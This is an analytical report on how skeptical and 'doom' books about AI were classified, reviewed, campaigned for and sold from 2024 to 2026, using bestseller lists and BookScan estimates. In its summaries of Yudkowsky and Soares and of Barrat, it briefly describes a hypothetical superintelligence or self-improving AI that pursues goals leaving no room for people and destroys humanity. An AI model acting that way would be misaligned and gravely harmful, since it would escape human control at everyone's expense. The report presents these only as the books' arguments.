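# How skeptical and doom books about AI sold and were reviewed

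## The books being compared

Since 2024, publishers have released two opposing groups of books about artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers. Skeptical authors argue that companies and the press oversell what AI can do, while doom authors argue that AI is on its way to becoming capable enough to kill everyone. The audience for both grew quickly after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and AI became an everyday subject. Which group has reached more people depends a good deal on how one classifies the books, and several of the best-known AI books of these years belong to neither.

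### The skeptical position

A skeptical book is one whose main claim is that people oversell AI's abilities or prospects. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made this case in *AI Snake Oil* (2024, paperback 2025). They concede that some AI, including ChatGPT, has potential, but they argue, according to Publishers Weekly's review of the book (2024), that a program that imitates patterns in text will always produce some falsehoods. They also attack predictive AI, software that forecasts what a person will do. Developers trained one such program on national data to estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial. When Cook County, Illinois, adopted it, the program did not adjust for the county's lower crime rate and recommended jail for thousands of people who posed no threat. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is an existential risk, meaning a threat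 to humanity's survival, and would rather readers worried about what people will do with it.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, write in *The AI Con* (2025) that the whole project of AI "has always been more fantasy than reality". One of their examples, according to Publishers Weekly's review, is the "driverless" taxi that usually needs help from a remote human driver. They argue that AI is already doing harm as employers use it to devalue work, developers take data without permission, and surveillance spreads. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker criticizes the visions of the future behind the industry. He treats space colonies, digital immortality and the rogue AI that exterminates humanity as products of the same shallow futurism, which he says draws effort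 away from real problems such as climate change. Erik Larson made an earlier skeptical case in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2021, before ChatGPT. He argued that nobody knows how to program abduction, the kind of reasoning in which a person guesses at the best explanation for a few odd facts, and that without it there is no known way to reach general intelligence.

The main skeptical title of 2026 is Cory Doctorow's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. Doctorow uses "centaur" for a person whom a machine assists and "reverse centaur" for a person who assists a machine, for instance by checking its output at a speed no human can keep up. He thinks investors are the real audience for AI hype, and his publisher's blurb calls even the tales of a robot apocalypse "a calculated attempt to bolster the fearsome power of AI". Most of the skeptics likewise regard the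 doom books as part of the overselling.

### The doom position

"Doom book" is press shorthand, used here without judgement, for a trade book whose main claim is that advanced AI may cause human extinction. The central example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental work. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can choose a superintelligence's goals, because developers train such systems rather than write them line by line. They argue that it would end up with goals that leave no room for people and would have the means to pursue them. They therefore call for an immediate halt to its development. The American edition is subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, and the Bodley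 Head edition has the milder subtitle *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*.

James Barrat, a filmmaker who had already written one book on the subject, *Our Final Invention*, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Explosion*. The title refers to a feedback loop in which an AI improves its own design and each improved version is better at improving itself. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Barrat predicts a system "a million times more intelligent" than humans that will probably destroy the species, and admits that he doesn't think humanity will make it. The doom label fits him well, although Barrat's table of contents (2025) also includes chapters on unreliable systems and on generative AI in court, and the publisher's blurb describes today's AI as "error-prone", as Narayanan might. But Barrat treats unreliability as another reason to fear future AI.

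Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* (2026) is a looser fit, for reasons that come up below.

### The titles

A third group consists of two prominent company-critique books, which deal mainly with the conduct and power of firms and their owners and can be written without taking a side on what AI can do. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is an account of OpenAI, and Gil Durán's *The Nerd Reich* (2026) is about antidemocratic ideas among technology billionaires. Gary Marcus's *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), Robert Wright's *The God Test* (2026) and Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) mix the positions. Prices in the table are American list prices for the first edition unless a cell notes otherwise.

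| Group | Title | Author | Publisher | Date | Price | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical (forerunner) | *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | Larson | Harvard University Press | 2021 | — | Nobody knows how to program the guesswork that general intelligence requires |
| Skeptical | *AI Snake Oil* | Narayanan and Kapoor | Princeton University Press | September 2024 | $24.95 | Companies sell AI products, prediction software included, that don't work and may never work |
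| Skeptical | *More Everything Forever* | Becker | Basic Books | April 2025 | $32 | Silicon Valley's futures, the killer AI included, rest on bad science |
| Skeptical | *The AI Con* | Bender and Hanna | Harper | May 2025 | $32 | AI is mostly hype, and employers use the hype against workers |
| Skeptical | *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* | Doctorow | MCD/Farrar, Straus and Giroux | June 2026 | £14.99 (UK hardback) | AI can't do your job, but the claim that it can keeps investors paying |
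| Doom | *The Intelligence Explosion* | Barrat | St. Martin's | September 2025 | $30 | Self-improving AI will probably destroy humanity |
| Doom | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yudkowsky and Soares | Little, Brown | September 2025 | $30 | Superintelligence would kill everyone, so its development must stop |
| Doom (loosely) | *Obsolete* | Lovely | OR Books and Nation Books | September 2026 | $22.95 (paperback) | A few companies are trying to replace all human labor and the public should stop them |
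| Company-critique | *Empire of AI* | Hao | Penguin Press | May 2025 | $20 (later edition) | OpenAI and its rivals behave like empires, taking data, labor and resources |
| Company-critique | *The Nerd Reich* | Durán | Simon & Schuster | August 2026 | — | Technology billionaires are promoting rule without democracy |
| Mixed | *Taming Silicon Valley* | Marcus | MIT Press | September 2024 | $18.95 (paperback) | Today's AI is unreliable and dangerous, and only public pressure will bring regulation |
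| Mixed | *The God Test* | Wright | Simon & Schuster | June 2026 | $30 | AI could bring catastrophe or a far better world, depending on whether people cooperate |
| Mixed | *The AGI Chronicles* | Roose | Farrar, Straus and Giroux | October 2026 | $33 | The race to superintelligence may outrun efforts to make it safe |

### Why some books resist sorting

Bender and Hanna are wrong if AI turns out to do most of what its makers promise, and Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong if superintelligence proves impossible or easy to control. Neither outcome would do much to discredit Hao's reporting on how OpenAI behaved, because it doesn't depend on what the company's models can do.

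This is why the report keeps the company-critique books separate from the skeptical ones, and the choice affects the comparison. The publishers of *Empire of AI* and *The Nerd Reich* both advertise them as New York Times bestsellers. Counting them as skeptical would add two bestsellers to that side, though their buyers weren't necessarily buying an argument that AI doesn't work. Becker's book is the hardest to classify. Its subtitle, "AI Overlords, Space Empires, and Silicon Valley's Crusade to Control the Fate of Humanity", would suit *The Nerd Reich* about as well. But Becker's case depends on the predicted futures being scientifically worthless, which is a claim about AI's prospects, so the report counts his book as skeptical.

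Doctorow belongs with the skeptics. In an interview for *Lawfare*, Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026) introduced his argument as one in which the investment bubble matters more than what the technology can or can't do, but the bubble argument itself depends on AI falling short. In a passage quoted in Kirkus Reviews' notice of *The Reverse Centaur's Guide*, Doctorow reasons that AI companies can repay their investors only by displacing a great deal of well-paid labor. If AI could do that work, investors might get their money back and there would be no bubble. He says AI scientists "haven't even invented a tool that can do your job for you", though he allows that AI has promise in medicine, data analysis and creative work.

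*Obsolete* is harder to classify as a skeptical or doom book. Lovely's main charge is that a small group of people is trying to "render us obsolete" by building machines that replace human labor. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) presents this as political economy and as an alternative to the choice between utopia and apocalypse. The publisher's page promises to cut through "false binaries", including whether AI is "an existing harm or an existential threat". Patrick McKenzie, introducing a podcast with Lovely, *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity*, describes the argument over AI risk as three-sided. But an earlier description of the book, still on Tomlinsons' listing, pitches it as a book about existential risk, the first to put capitalist and great-power competition at the center. An essay from the Hoover Institution casts Lovely as a "prophet" on the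 opposite side from Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who looks forward to "machines of loving grace".

Lovely accepts that AI may become able to do what people do, which the skeptics reject, and he wants its makers stopped. That puts him closer to Yudkowsky than to Bender. But unlike *If Anyone Builds It*, his book *Obsolete* doesn't depend on the claim that AI could cause extinction. *Obsolete* alone is therefore weak evidence about doom books in general.

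Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, doesn't fit into any one camp. He describes present AI as "a mess, seductive but unreliable", a line quoted in Kirkus Reviews' notice of *Taming Silicon Valley* that any skeptic would agree with. His publisher's blurb lists "the downfall of democracy, or even our extinction" among the possible results. He also criticizes the companies, and wants public pressure to force regulation, starting with a boycott of those that use artists' work without consent or pay. He hopes the result will be a "thriving, AI-positive world". These positions are compatible, since a system can be bad at its job and still do great harm when companies deploy it everywhere.

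The mixed books of 2026 lean toward alarm. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The God Test* (2026), Wright foresees possible "irreversible dystopia, even catastrophe", including a worldwide authoritarian state under human or machine control, but is cautiously optimistic that empathy and cooperation can avert it. He was less reassuring in an interview with Fortune (2026), saying "it is going to be an earthquake". Roose's book is a reported history of the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and only its conclusion, in which Kirkus Reviews (2026) found him "concerned that we are running out of time", would suit a doom book. Television coverage focused on the alarm, and CBS News took the headline of *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026) from his remark about "very intelligent, charming sociopaths". Counting Wright and Roose as doom authors would give that group two well-known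 names from large publishers, and counting Hao and Durán as skeptics would give the skeptics the same kind of advantage, so it seems fair to do neither.

Two other 2026 books partly fit the company-critique group. Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor's *End Times Fascism*, which Kirkus Reviews lists for publication on 15 September, links technology billionaires with religious and nationalist believers in a coming collapse. Paris Marx's *Hyperscale* was still on preorder at $31 in early September, so it had little record of sales or reviews.

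### Publishers, names and dates

Five corporate groups dominate American trade publishing, and every 2025 title in the table comes from one of them. When a large house expects demand, it can print tens of thousands of copies before publication and ship them widely, because shops may return unsold copies and the house can absorb the loss. Its sales staff pitch the book to chain buyers months ahead. It can pay for a place on a shop's front table, and its publicists already know television producers and review editors. Most of a large house's titles get little of this support, and publishers seldom disclose real print runs, so the publisher's name is a rough guide to how widely a book was distributed and promoted.

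Princeton and MIT run nonprofit presses that mainly publish scholarship. University presses tend to print cautiously, keep books available for years, and sell to libraries and courses as well as shops. Princeton released a $16.95 paperback of *AI Snake Oil* a year after the hardcover, and Ingram Academic, a distributor for scholarly publishers, carries it. Sales spread over years barely show up in a publication-week count.

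A small press such as OR Books has less money for printing and publicity, and the author has to do much of the selling. Lovely's website for *Obsolete* asks visitors to review the book on Amazon and to mark it "Want to Read" on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. It also has a row of press logos, a couple of which link to articles from 2025, before the book existed, though Vox and Jacobin did cover the book itself in September 2026. The release dates also varied. Tomlinsons listed the book for October 2025, OR Books later planned to send copies to its own customers in May 2026, ahead of the shops, and the distributor lists 15 September. When sales are spread over months like this, first-week sales (copies sold in the week of publication, preorders included) tend to look weak whatever the demand.

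The writers also differed in how well known they were, independently of these other differences. Doctorow had a recent bestseller, *Enshittification*, whose title is a word he had put into general use. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, lists a New York Times review of his new book within two weeks of its publication. Roose writes for that newspaper. Narayanan and Kapoor had appeared on *Time*'s list of the most influential people in AI, which probably means more to people already following the subject than to casual book buyers.

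Older books have had longer to collect sales and ratings. *AI Snake Oil* came out in September 2024, two years before *The AGI Chronicles*. The technology has also changed in that time. Jacobin's September 2026 review opens with a software engineer whose colleagues respond to every hard problem by asking why he doesn't give it to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which then solves it in minutes. A reader with that experience will approach a book about AI's limits differently from one who had mainly seen the chatbots of 2024.

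The fairest comparison is therefore among four hardcovers that large publishers released in 2025. The books by Becker and by Bender and Hanna cost $32, and those by Barrat and by Yudkowsky and Soares cost $30. Two of the four share a corporate parent, since Hachette owns Becker's publisher, Basic Books, and is listed on Apple Books as the seller of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barrat's book came out in the same month as Yudkowsky and Soares's and has nearly the same message, so if theirs did far better, the message alone can't explain the difference.

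## Bestseller lists and the campaigns behind them

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* spent one week on the New York Times hardcover list in autumn 2025. *The Nerd Reich*, a book about technology billionaires and democracy, entered the same list five places higher the following summer. There is no sign that any skeptical book made a national list, though the evidence on that point is thin. A book's place on a list depends on how many copies it sells in a few days and which other books are new, so these results are hard to interpret without knowing how the lists work.

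### How the Times compiles its list

The Times ranks books by their sales over one week. Horowitz-Ghazi (2026) reports in NPR's *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists* that the paper surveys tens of thousands of stores every week and keeps their identities secret. Authors can only guess which stores report and how the paper weights the figures. Patrick Healy, the assistant managing editor who oversees the list team, said the data cover most book sales in the country. The Times analyzes the figures rather than simply adding them up. A spokesperson, quoted in HowStuffWorks' *The Non-science Behind The New York Times Best Sellers List*, called the result "a detailed analysis of book sales from a wide range of retailers".

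The sales week ends on a Saturday, and the ranking appears in the Book Review dated fifteen days later. *If Anyone Builds It* went on sale in the United States on Tuesday, 16 September 2025, so its first week ended four days later, on 20 September, and counted toward the list dated 5 October.

Those few days also included months of preorders, because shops record a preorder as a sale when the book comes out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, announced the book in May. In *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), MIRI told its supporters, "Pre-orders and first-week sales count together". An order placed in June therefore counted as much toward the October list as a shop purchase on publication day, but a purchase made in October did not count toward the book's debut.

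The editors then look for attempts to buy a place. Laura McGrath, a professor at Temple University who teaches the history of bestsellers, told Horowitz-Ghazi that authors have tried this for as long as the list has existed. In 1966 the novelist Jacqueline Susann got to know booksellers around the country, worked out which shops reported to the Times, sent her readers to them, and bought copies there herself. Modern campaigns rely more on bulk orders. McGrath's examples of bulk buyers are a politician's political action committee, a minister's megachurch, and firms that business authors hire for the purpose. In 1995 it came out that *The Discipline of Market Leaders* had got onto the list with the help of such a firm. That year the Times began printing a dagger beside books with bulk sales, where it could detect them.

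Healy says the lists are meant to reflect "organic demand". That rules out a firm that buys five thousand copies and stores them in a warehouse. It is less clear whether it rules out five thousand people who each buy a copy partly to get the book on the list, since they are real customers, many of them will read it, and shops can't tell them from other buyers. Garrison Lovely asked for help with *Obsolete* on a forum for effective altruists, a movement of people trying to do the most good they can, many of whom worry about AI. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, he offered groups 20% off for five copies or more, rising to 40% off for a hundred, but warned that bulk orders "generally don't count toward bestseller rankings" and said individual preorders would help the launch most.

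The Times divides its bestsellers into several lists. The hardcover nonfiction list has fifteen places. Another list combines each title's print and e-book sales, paperbacks have their own list, and cookbooks, diets and self-help go into a separate advice category. A book can therefore hold two positions in the same week, and its publisher will quote the better one.

The campaign can keep helping the book and its author long after the week is over. McGrath describes a "rich-gets-richer effect", in which the bestseller label itself brings more sales. Shops give bestsellers more space, and the author can use the label in every later biography.

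### Lists that count copies

Publishers Weekly, the American book trade's magazine, ranks books by the raw number of copies sold. Its figures come from BookScan, a paid service run by the research company Circana. BookScan counts print copies sold at reporting American retailers, so it leaves out e-books, audiobooks and library loans. According to Publishers Weekly (2025), the data cover independent and chain bookstores, wholesalers and distributors.

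Publishers Weekly's hardcover list for the week to 20 September, reproduced in WTOP's *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW*, has *If Anyone Builds It* at number 13. The Times had it at number 8 that week, according to The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), an archive of old lists. The ranks differ because Publishers Weekly puts cookbooks and advice in with other nonfiction. Five of the twelve titles ahead of the book were in those categories: a self-help book by Mel Robbins, a biblical diet and three cookbooks. Without them it would have been eighth there too. The match is partly luck, since the Times also ranked Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* above it, a book from early 2024 that was too old for Publishers Weekly's list of new releases. But the titles that appear on both lists are in the same order. Any adjustments the Times made that week don't seem to have helped or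 hurt Yudkowsky and Soares.

Lower down the list, the two methods can produce different rankings. LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025) shows Steven Pinker's new book at number 12 the following week, Kevin Fredericks's at 13 and Hunter Prosper's at 14. The counts in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) put them in the opposite order. Prosper's book sold 3,922 copies and Fredericks's sold 3,767, while Pinker's was outside the top 25, where the last title sold 3,694. Both lists cover hardcovers, so e-books can't explain the difference. The Times must be surveying different shops or weighting them differently. The gaps are only a few hundred copies, but near the bottom of the list that is enough to move a book several places or off it.

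USA Today also ranks by sales, but it puts 150 titles of every kind into one list, so a book about AI has to compete with thrillers, romances and picture books. Publishers usually advertise a place on that list. The blurb for Joe Manchin's memoir, which came out the same week as Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, mentions both the Times and USA Today lists. The retail description of *If Anyone Builds It* opens with "INSTANT NEW YORK TIMES BESTSELLER" and doesn't mention USA Today.

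Britain's best-known list, in the Sunday Times, ranks books by Nielsen BookScan's count of sales in British shops. It leaves less room for editors' judgement than the New York Times list and doesn't include e-books. The British edition of *If Anyone Builds It* came out on a Thursday, two days after the American one, so its first week had only three days of sales. In its year-end appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) cited the New York Times and several best-of-year lists as evidence of the book's success, but not a place on the Sunday Times list, which it probably would have mentioned to donors if the book had earned one.

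### The positions

| Book | Group | List | Sales period | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Doom | New York Times, combined print and e-book nonfiction | Week to 20 September 2025 | 7 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Doom | New York Times, hardcover nonfiction | Week to 20 September 2025 | 8 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Doom | Publishers Weekly, hardcover nonfiction | Week to 20 September 2025 | 13 |
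| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Doom | New York Times, hardcover nonfiction | Week to 27 September 2025 | Outside the top 15 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Doom | Publishers Weekly, hardcover nonfiction | Weeks to 27 September and 4 October 2025 | Outside the top 25 |
| *The Nerd Reich* | Company-critique | New York Times, hardcover nonfiction | Debut, after August 2026 release | 3 |
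| *Empire of AI* | Company-critique | New York Times | 2025 or later | Bestseller, rank not advertised |

*If Anyone Builds It* ranked one place higher on the combined list than in hardcover, although the combined list has more competitors. The most likely reason is that its buyers chose e-books more often than buyers of the books around it, which wouldn't be surprising for a book about computers, but a one-place difference is weak evidence.

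The book spent one week on the hardcover list. It had dropped off by the list dated 12 October, and Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) still did not include it in the top 25 for the week to 4 October. It may have stayed longer on the combined list, but MIRI's later accounts mention only the two placements soon after release.

Eight books first appeared on the hardcover list on 5 October, and five of them were gone a week later. The five were Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, Mary Roach's *Replaceable You*, memoirs by Manchin and the music producer Mark Ronson, and a book by Randi Weingarten, who leads one of America's largest teachers' unions. A one-week run in September isn't a sign of failure, because publishers bring out many of their biggest titles in early autumn. Kamala Harris's campaign memoir arrived the next week and sold 170,124 print copies,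 and new books by Jen Hatmaker and Priscilla Presley also entered the top five. The same sales in February might have kept *If Anyone Builds It* on the list longer.

There is no evidence that it came back. The Times's hardcover list for 22 November 2026, in LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2026), doesn't include it, and none of the fifteen titles is mainly about AI. Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles*, then about a month old, was also missing. The list covers only the week to 7 November, and a paperback would be on a separate list, but a large revival of interest in AI books that autumn ought to have put at least one in the top fifteen.

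The company-critique books did well. Gil Durán announced in his newsletter, The Nerd Reich, that his book had debuted at number 3 in hardcover nonfiction, the best position in the table. He thanked the people who had preordered it, bought it in the first week or asked their library to get it, and noted that first-time authors seldom make the list. The publisher of Hao's *Empire of AI* calls it a New York Times bestseller but gives no rank and doesn't use "instant", which publishers reserve for books that make the list on release. Hao's book may have entered later, or the publisher may have preferred to lead with its prize.

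I found no bestseller-list position for the skeptical books *AI Snake Oil*, *The AI Con*, Becker's *More Everything Forever* or Doctorow's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor added a note on their book's first year to AI as Normal Technology's *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*. They listed talks, podcasts, a new preface, good reviews and places on three best-of-year lists, but did not claim the book was a bestseller. The publisher's description of *The AI Con* on Apple Books opens by calling it "a smart, incisive work of technology criticism", whereas publishers normally open by saying a book is a bestseller if it is one. Doctorow's book is the most likely to have made a list, because he had already written a bestseller.

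This is weak evidence, because publishers sometimes leave a low ranking or a regional list out of their copy, and a book can miss the top fifteen by a few dozen sales. The lists dated 13 October 2024 and 1 June 2025, which cover the launch weeks of *AI Snake Oil* and *The AI Con*, would settle the matter for those two books. Still, it seems unlikely that either made the Times's main hardcover list without anyone involved mentioning it.

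### The campaign for *If Anyone Builds It*

MIRI was fairly open about trying to get the book onto the list. A month after announcing the book, it told newsletter readers that preorders were "exceptionally helpful" and offered two online events only for people who preordered. In August, Soares would talk with Tim Urban, who writes the popular blog Wait But Why, and then take questions. In September, both authors would hold a question session. The same newsletter invited readers with a talent for graphic design to enter a competition to design advertisements for the book.

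By publication day the campaign had the publisher's staff, a hired publicist (DEY) and a team of web developers from Lightcone, which runs a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. MIRI told supporters that "this week matters a lot" and suggested they buy a few copies as Christmas gifts if they agreed that the book's success would help change the national and international conversation. It also asked them to post reviews on Amazon and Goodreads, make videos and start reading groups, and offered to help the groups, possibly by supplying copies. The staff member who wrote the post said the project had taken nearly all their energy for the past six months.

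None of this is improper, and most of it is ordinary publicity. Asking people to buy a few copies for friends is very different from hiring a firm to buy thousands. Unusually, though, the buyers were helping a cause. Someone who thinks that AI may kill everyone, and that a bestseller might help prevent it, has a reason to buy the book in the right week even if they have already read the argument many times.

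The campaign also did not have to pay for itself. According to MIRI, producing and promoting the book cost far more than it brought in, and the authors had said before publication that they would never "see a dime" unless sales dramatically exceeded their expectations. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 on all its work, and its communications team of roughly seven people, including the two authors, spent much of the year on the book. An ordinary author could not afford to promote a $30 hardcover this way, but a nonprofit that wants to change public opinion can treat the loss as a program expense.

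In its March 2026 newsletter, MIRI thanked its community and said the book might have missed the Times list without them. It also asked them to see *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk, on its opening weekend. Early ticket sales help determine how long cinemas keep a film, much as early book sales help determine a place on the bestseller lists. MIRI suggested that supporters bring friends, organize groups or buy out a theater, and said it would consider helping with the cost. Because MIRI was asking for their support again, it had good reason to credit their earlier purchases, so its claim needs some independent support.

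### The skeptics' own channels

The skeptical authors also had sizeable audiences and asked them to preorder. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a newsletter that was then called AI Snake Oil, like their book. When orders opened, they asked readers who had enjoyed the newsletter and wanted to support their work to "please preorder". The newsletter's page has shown more than 61,000 subscribers, but the figure is undated and may have been lower when the book launched.

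That is a large audience that already liked the authors' writing. In the autumn week described above, fewer than 3,700 print copies could put a book at the bottom of the Times's hardcover list. If the cutoff was about the same when *AI Snake Oil* came out, and the newsletter was already about that size, roughly 6% of subscribers buying within the same few days could have put it there. A response that high would be unusual for a mailing list, since many subscribers read only the free posts and some live abroad, where their purchases don't count. But the estimate shows that the book didn't miss the list for lack of an audience.

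Narayanan and Kapoor promoted their book more as course material than as a publishing event. They put the thirty-page first chapter online for free. They also held three free launch events, which were an online talk at the San Francisco bookshop City Lights on publication day, another for Princeton alumni a week later, and an evening at the Princeton public library a month after publication. They promised exercises and discussion questions so that teachers could assign the book. A lecturer who assigns it every spring may generate forty sales a year, all of them after the first week.

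Bender and Hanna criticize overblown claims about AI in their podcast and newsletter, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. On 10 December 2024, five months before publication, they announced that *The AI Con* was available to order. In the spring they promoted the book in an episode about a forecast of inevitable superhuman AI, joking that their book was the truly inevitable thing. They asked American listeners to order it to have it "the instant it's available". More than 350 people came to the launch event with the writer Vauhini Vara, according to *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, and a tour of online and in-person events followed in May and June. By early June, Bender and Hanna (2025) described "a wild few weeks with non-stop media work" in *THE AI CON Publicity Tour*.

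The skeptics also publicized their books, but their appeals were milder. They invited readers to get a copy early or to support writers they liked. In the notices that survive, they don't explain how the lists work, reward early orders or suggest buying several copies. They also had no paid staff comparable to MIRI's. Bender, Hanna, Narayanan and Kapoor all had other jobs, and their publishers had other books to promote.

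### How much early buying explains

MIRI's claim that the book might have missed the list without its community is plausible, and Publishers Weekly's figures allow a rough check. In its first week, *If Anyone Builds It* ranked below David McCullough's *History Matters*, whose running total implies sales of about 9,200 copies that week, so it sold fewer than that in print. If the Times's cutoff was close to the following week's, losing perhaps 5,000 or 6,000 sales at the very most would have kept the book off the hardcover list, and a smaller loss would have been enough if its sales were well short of McCullough's. A movement with its own forums, meetups and charities could supply that many purchases, but the number isn't trivial, and nobody can say how many of those people would have bought the book anyway.

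The sharp drop in the second week also fits a launch that depended on preorders, but other books dropped just as fast without a movement behind them. Retired quarterback Terry Bradshaw's family cookbook fell from seventh place at Publishers Weekly to outside the top 25 that same week. Jill Lepore's history of the Constitution fell from 11 to 32, then recovered to 19. *If Anyone Builds It* did not recover in the third week, which suggests that most of the people eager to own it already did.

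James Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* is the closest thing to a doom book without a campaign of this kind. It closely matches *If Anyone Builds It* in date, price and message, but it doesn't appear among the Times's fifteen hardcovers on 5 or 12 October or in the Publishers Weekly rankings for those weeks, though its launch week may have fallen earlier. Its publisher, St. Martin's, had two other books on the 5 October list, Bill O'Reilly's *Confronting Evil* at number 2 and Manchin's memoir at number 12. A large publisher and a warning that AI will destroy humanity were evidently not enough to keep a book near the top for long.

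Other factors besides MIRI's preorder drive probably contributed to the difference. Yudkowsky had spent two decades building a following, and the book had a blunter title and far more press attention than Barrat's. The campaign helped produce some of that attention, so their effects can't be fully separated. *The Nerd Reich*, which reached number 3 without a nonprofit's budget, also suggests that other factors matter. Durán had a newsletter and loyal readers who preordered, and his publisher booked major interviews for launch week.

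The gap between *If Anyone Builds It* and the skeptical books on the bestseller lists is only one week in hardcover and a higher place on the combined list, so early buying probably accounts for much of it. If the same buyers had spread their purchases from September to Christmas, the book would probably have missed the hardcover list and reached just as many people.

*Obsolete* is a harder test of what a campaign can do, because Lovely had a similar community to appeal to but a much smaller publisher. He knew which orders counted toward the bestseller lists and asked for them. But as a paperback, the book wasn't eligible for the hardcover list. OR Books also planned to sell early copies directly, and those sales wouldn't have gone through the shops that report to the Times, so some of Lovely's keenest readers may have bought copies that didn't help its ranking.

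## How many copies were sold

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* probably sold between 5,400 and 8,000 hardcovers in American shops in its first week, and fewer than 3,700 in its second. No public sales total seems to exist for it or for any of the skeptical books. The evidence consists of a few weekly counts, a secondhand preorder figure, a forecast, and the number of people who rated each book online. It suggests that *If Anyone Builds It* outsold James Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* and *The AI Con*, but it doesn't show by how much, and it gives almost no indication of how well *AI Snake Oil* sold.

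### What BookScan counts

Most of the sales figures in the press come from Circana's BookScan. Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, says it counts print copies sold to American customers at Amazon, Barnes & Noble, independent bookshops and chains such as Walmart. It doesn't count e-books, audiobooks, library copies, foreign sales or copies that publishers and authors sell directly, such as the copies of *Obsolete* that OR Books sells to its own customers. Circana collects e-book and audiobook figures from publishers through a separate service, but doesn't publish a combined total.

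How much BookScan undercounts sales depends on the book. Comics Beat's *Just how accurate is BookScan anyway* reports an extreme case from about 2013, in which the comics artist Colleen Doran found 542 hardcovers of one title in BookScan and 7,181 on the royalty statement. Comics sell heavily through specialist shops, while most of the AI books sell through the kinds of shops that BookScan covers, so their figures are unlikely to be off by as much. For the AI books, the bigger omission is probably e-books and audio. Friedman describes a similar argument over a recent memoir by Lindy West, which sold 1,800 print copies in its first week despite heavy press coverage. Some commentators replied that West had probably sold far more audiobooks.

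Publishers have more complete sales figures than BookScan, but theirs have gaps too. In a story on Michigan Public (2019), the publisher Dominique Raccah said that sales at the cash register, sales reported to the New York Times and sales reported to the publisher don't match. Some copies pass through distributors that supply many independent shops, and not all of those sales are reported back. Shops can also return unsold copies months later. According to The Steve Laube Agency's *The Mystery of Book Data*, only the author and publisher really know how many copies a book has sold, since nobody else tracks sales to organizations or most exports.

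Authors have little reason to share their sales figures unless they are impressive. An essayist in the Sydney Review of Books calls BookScan the most influential data in publishing, because it shapes authors' contracts, and describes it as practically closed to outsiders. An author with a modest figure would rather not publicize it before negotiating the next contract. The public also tends to overestimate how many copies books sell, so a respectable number can look like a failure. A basic BookScan subscription costs about $3,000 a year, and Circana turned Friedman down for one. But authors can see their own BookScan counts for free through Amazon, so the writers compared here could publish at least their American print sales.

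Publishers announce print runs, but these are a poor substitute for sales figures because they are only plans, and they mostly reflect how much confidence a publisher wants booksellers to have in a book. For early September 2025, Publishers Weekly listed announced printings of 350,000 for the thriller *Billion-Dollar Ransom*, by James Patterson and Duane Swierczynski, and 500,000 for Robert Galbraith's *The Hallmarked Man*.

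### The first weeks of the doom books

Publishers Weekly prints BookScan's unit counts beside its list of the 25 bestselling new hardcovers, which makes it the best free source. The reprints of the list for the first week of *If Anyone Builds It* give ranks without counts. Later lists give each book's running total as well as its sales for the week, so it is still possible to work out roughly what the book sold.

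As mentioned earlier, the sales of *History Matters* set an upper limit of about 9,200 copies for the debut week of *If Anyone Builds It*. A tighter limit comes from Jonathan Cahn's *The Avatar*, which ranked directly above *If Anyone Builds It* that week. According to Publishers Weekly, *The Avatar* had sold 30,871 copies by 6 September and 55,493 by 27 September, including 6,265 in the final week. That leaves 18,357 for the two weeks in between, the second of which was the debut week. If sales of *The Avatar* fell at a steady rate, it sold about 8,000 copies in the debut week, and *If Anyone Builds It* sold no more than that.

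Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Bestsellers* (2025) ranks Joseph Nguyen's *Don't Believe Everything You Think* at number 15, two places below *If Anyone Builds It*, so sales of Nguyen's book set the lower limit. The same subtraction gives it 10,890 copies over the two weeks, or about 5,400 a week. An even split is a reasonable guess because the book had been selling steadily for most of a year, though the true figure could be a few hundred copies lower. *If Anyone Builds It* therefore sold between about 5,400 and 8,000 hardcovers.

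That is a good result by publishing standards. Friedman reproduces a breakdown by Kristen McLean, then an analyst at BookScan, of 45,571 new titles from ten large publishers over 52 weeks. About two thirds sold fewer than 1,000 print copies, and only one in eight reached 5,000. *If Anyone Builds It* probably passed 5,000 in five days.

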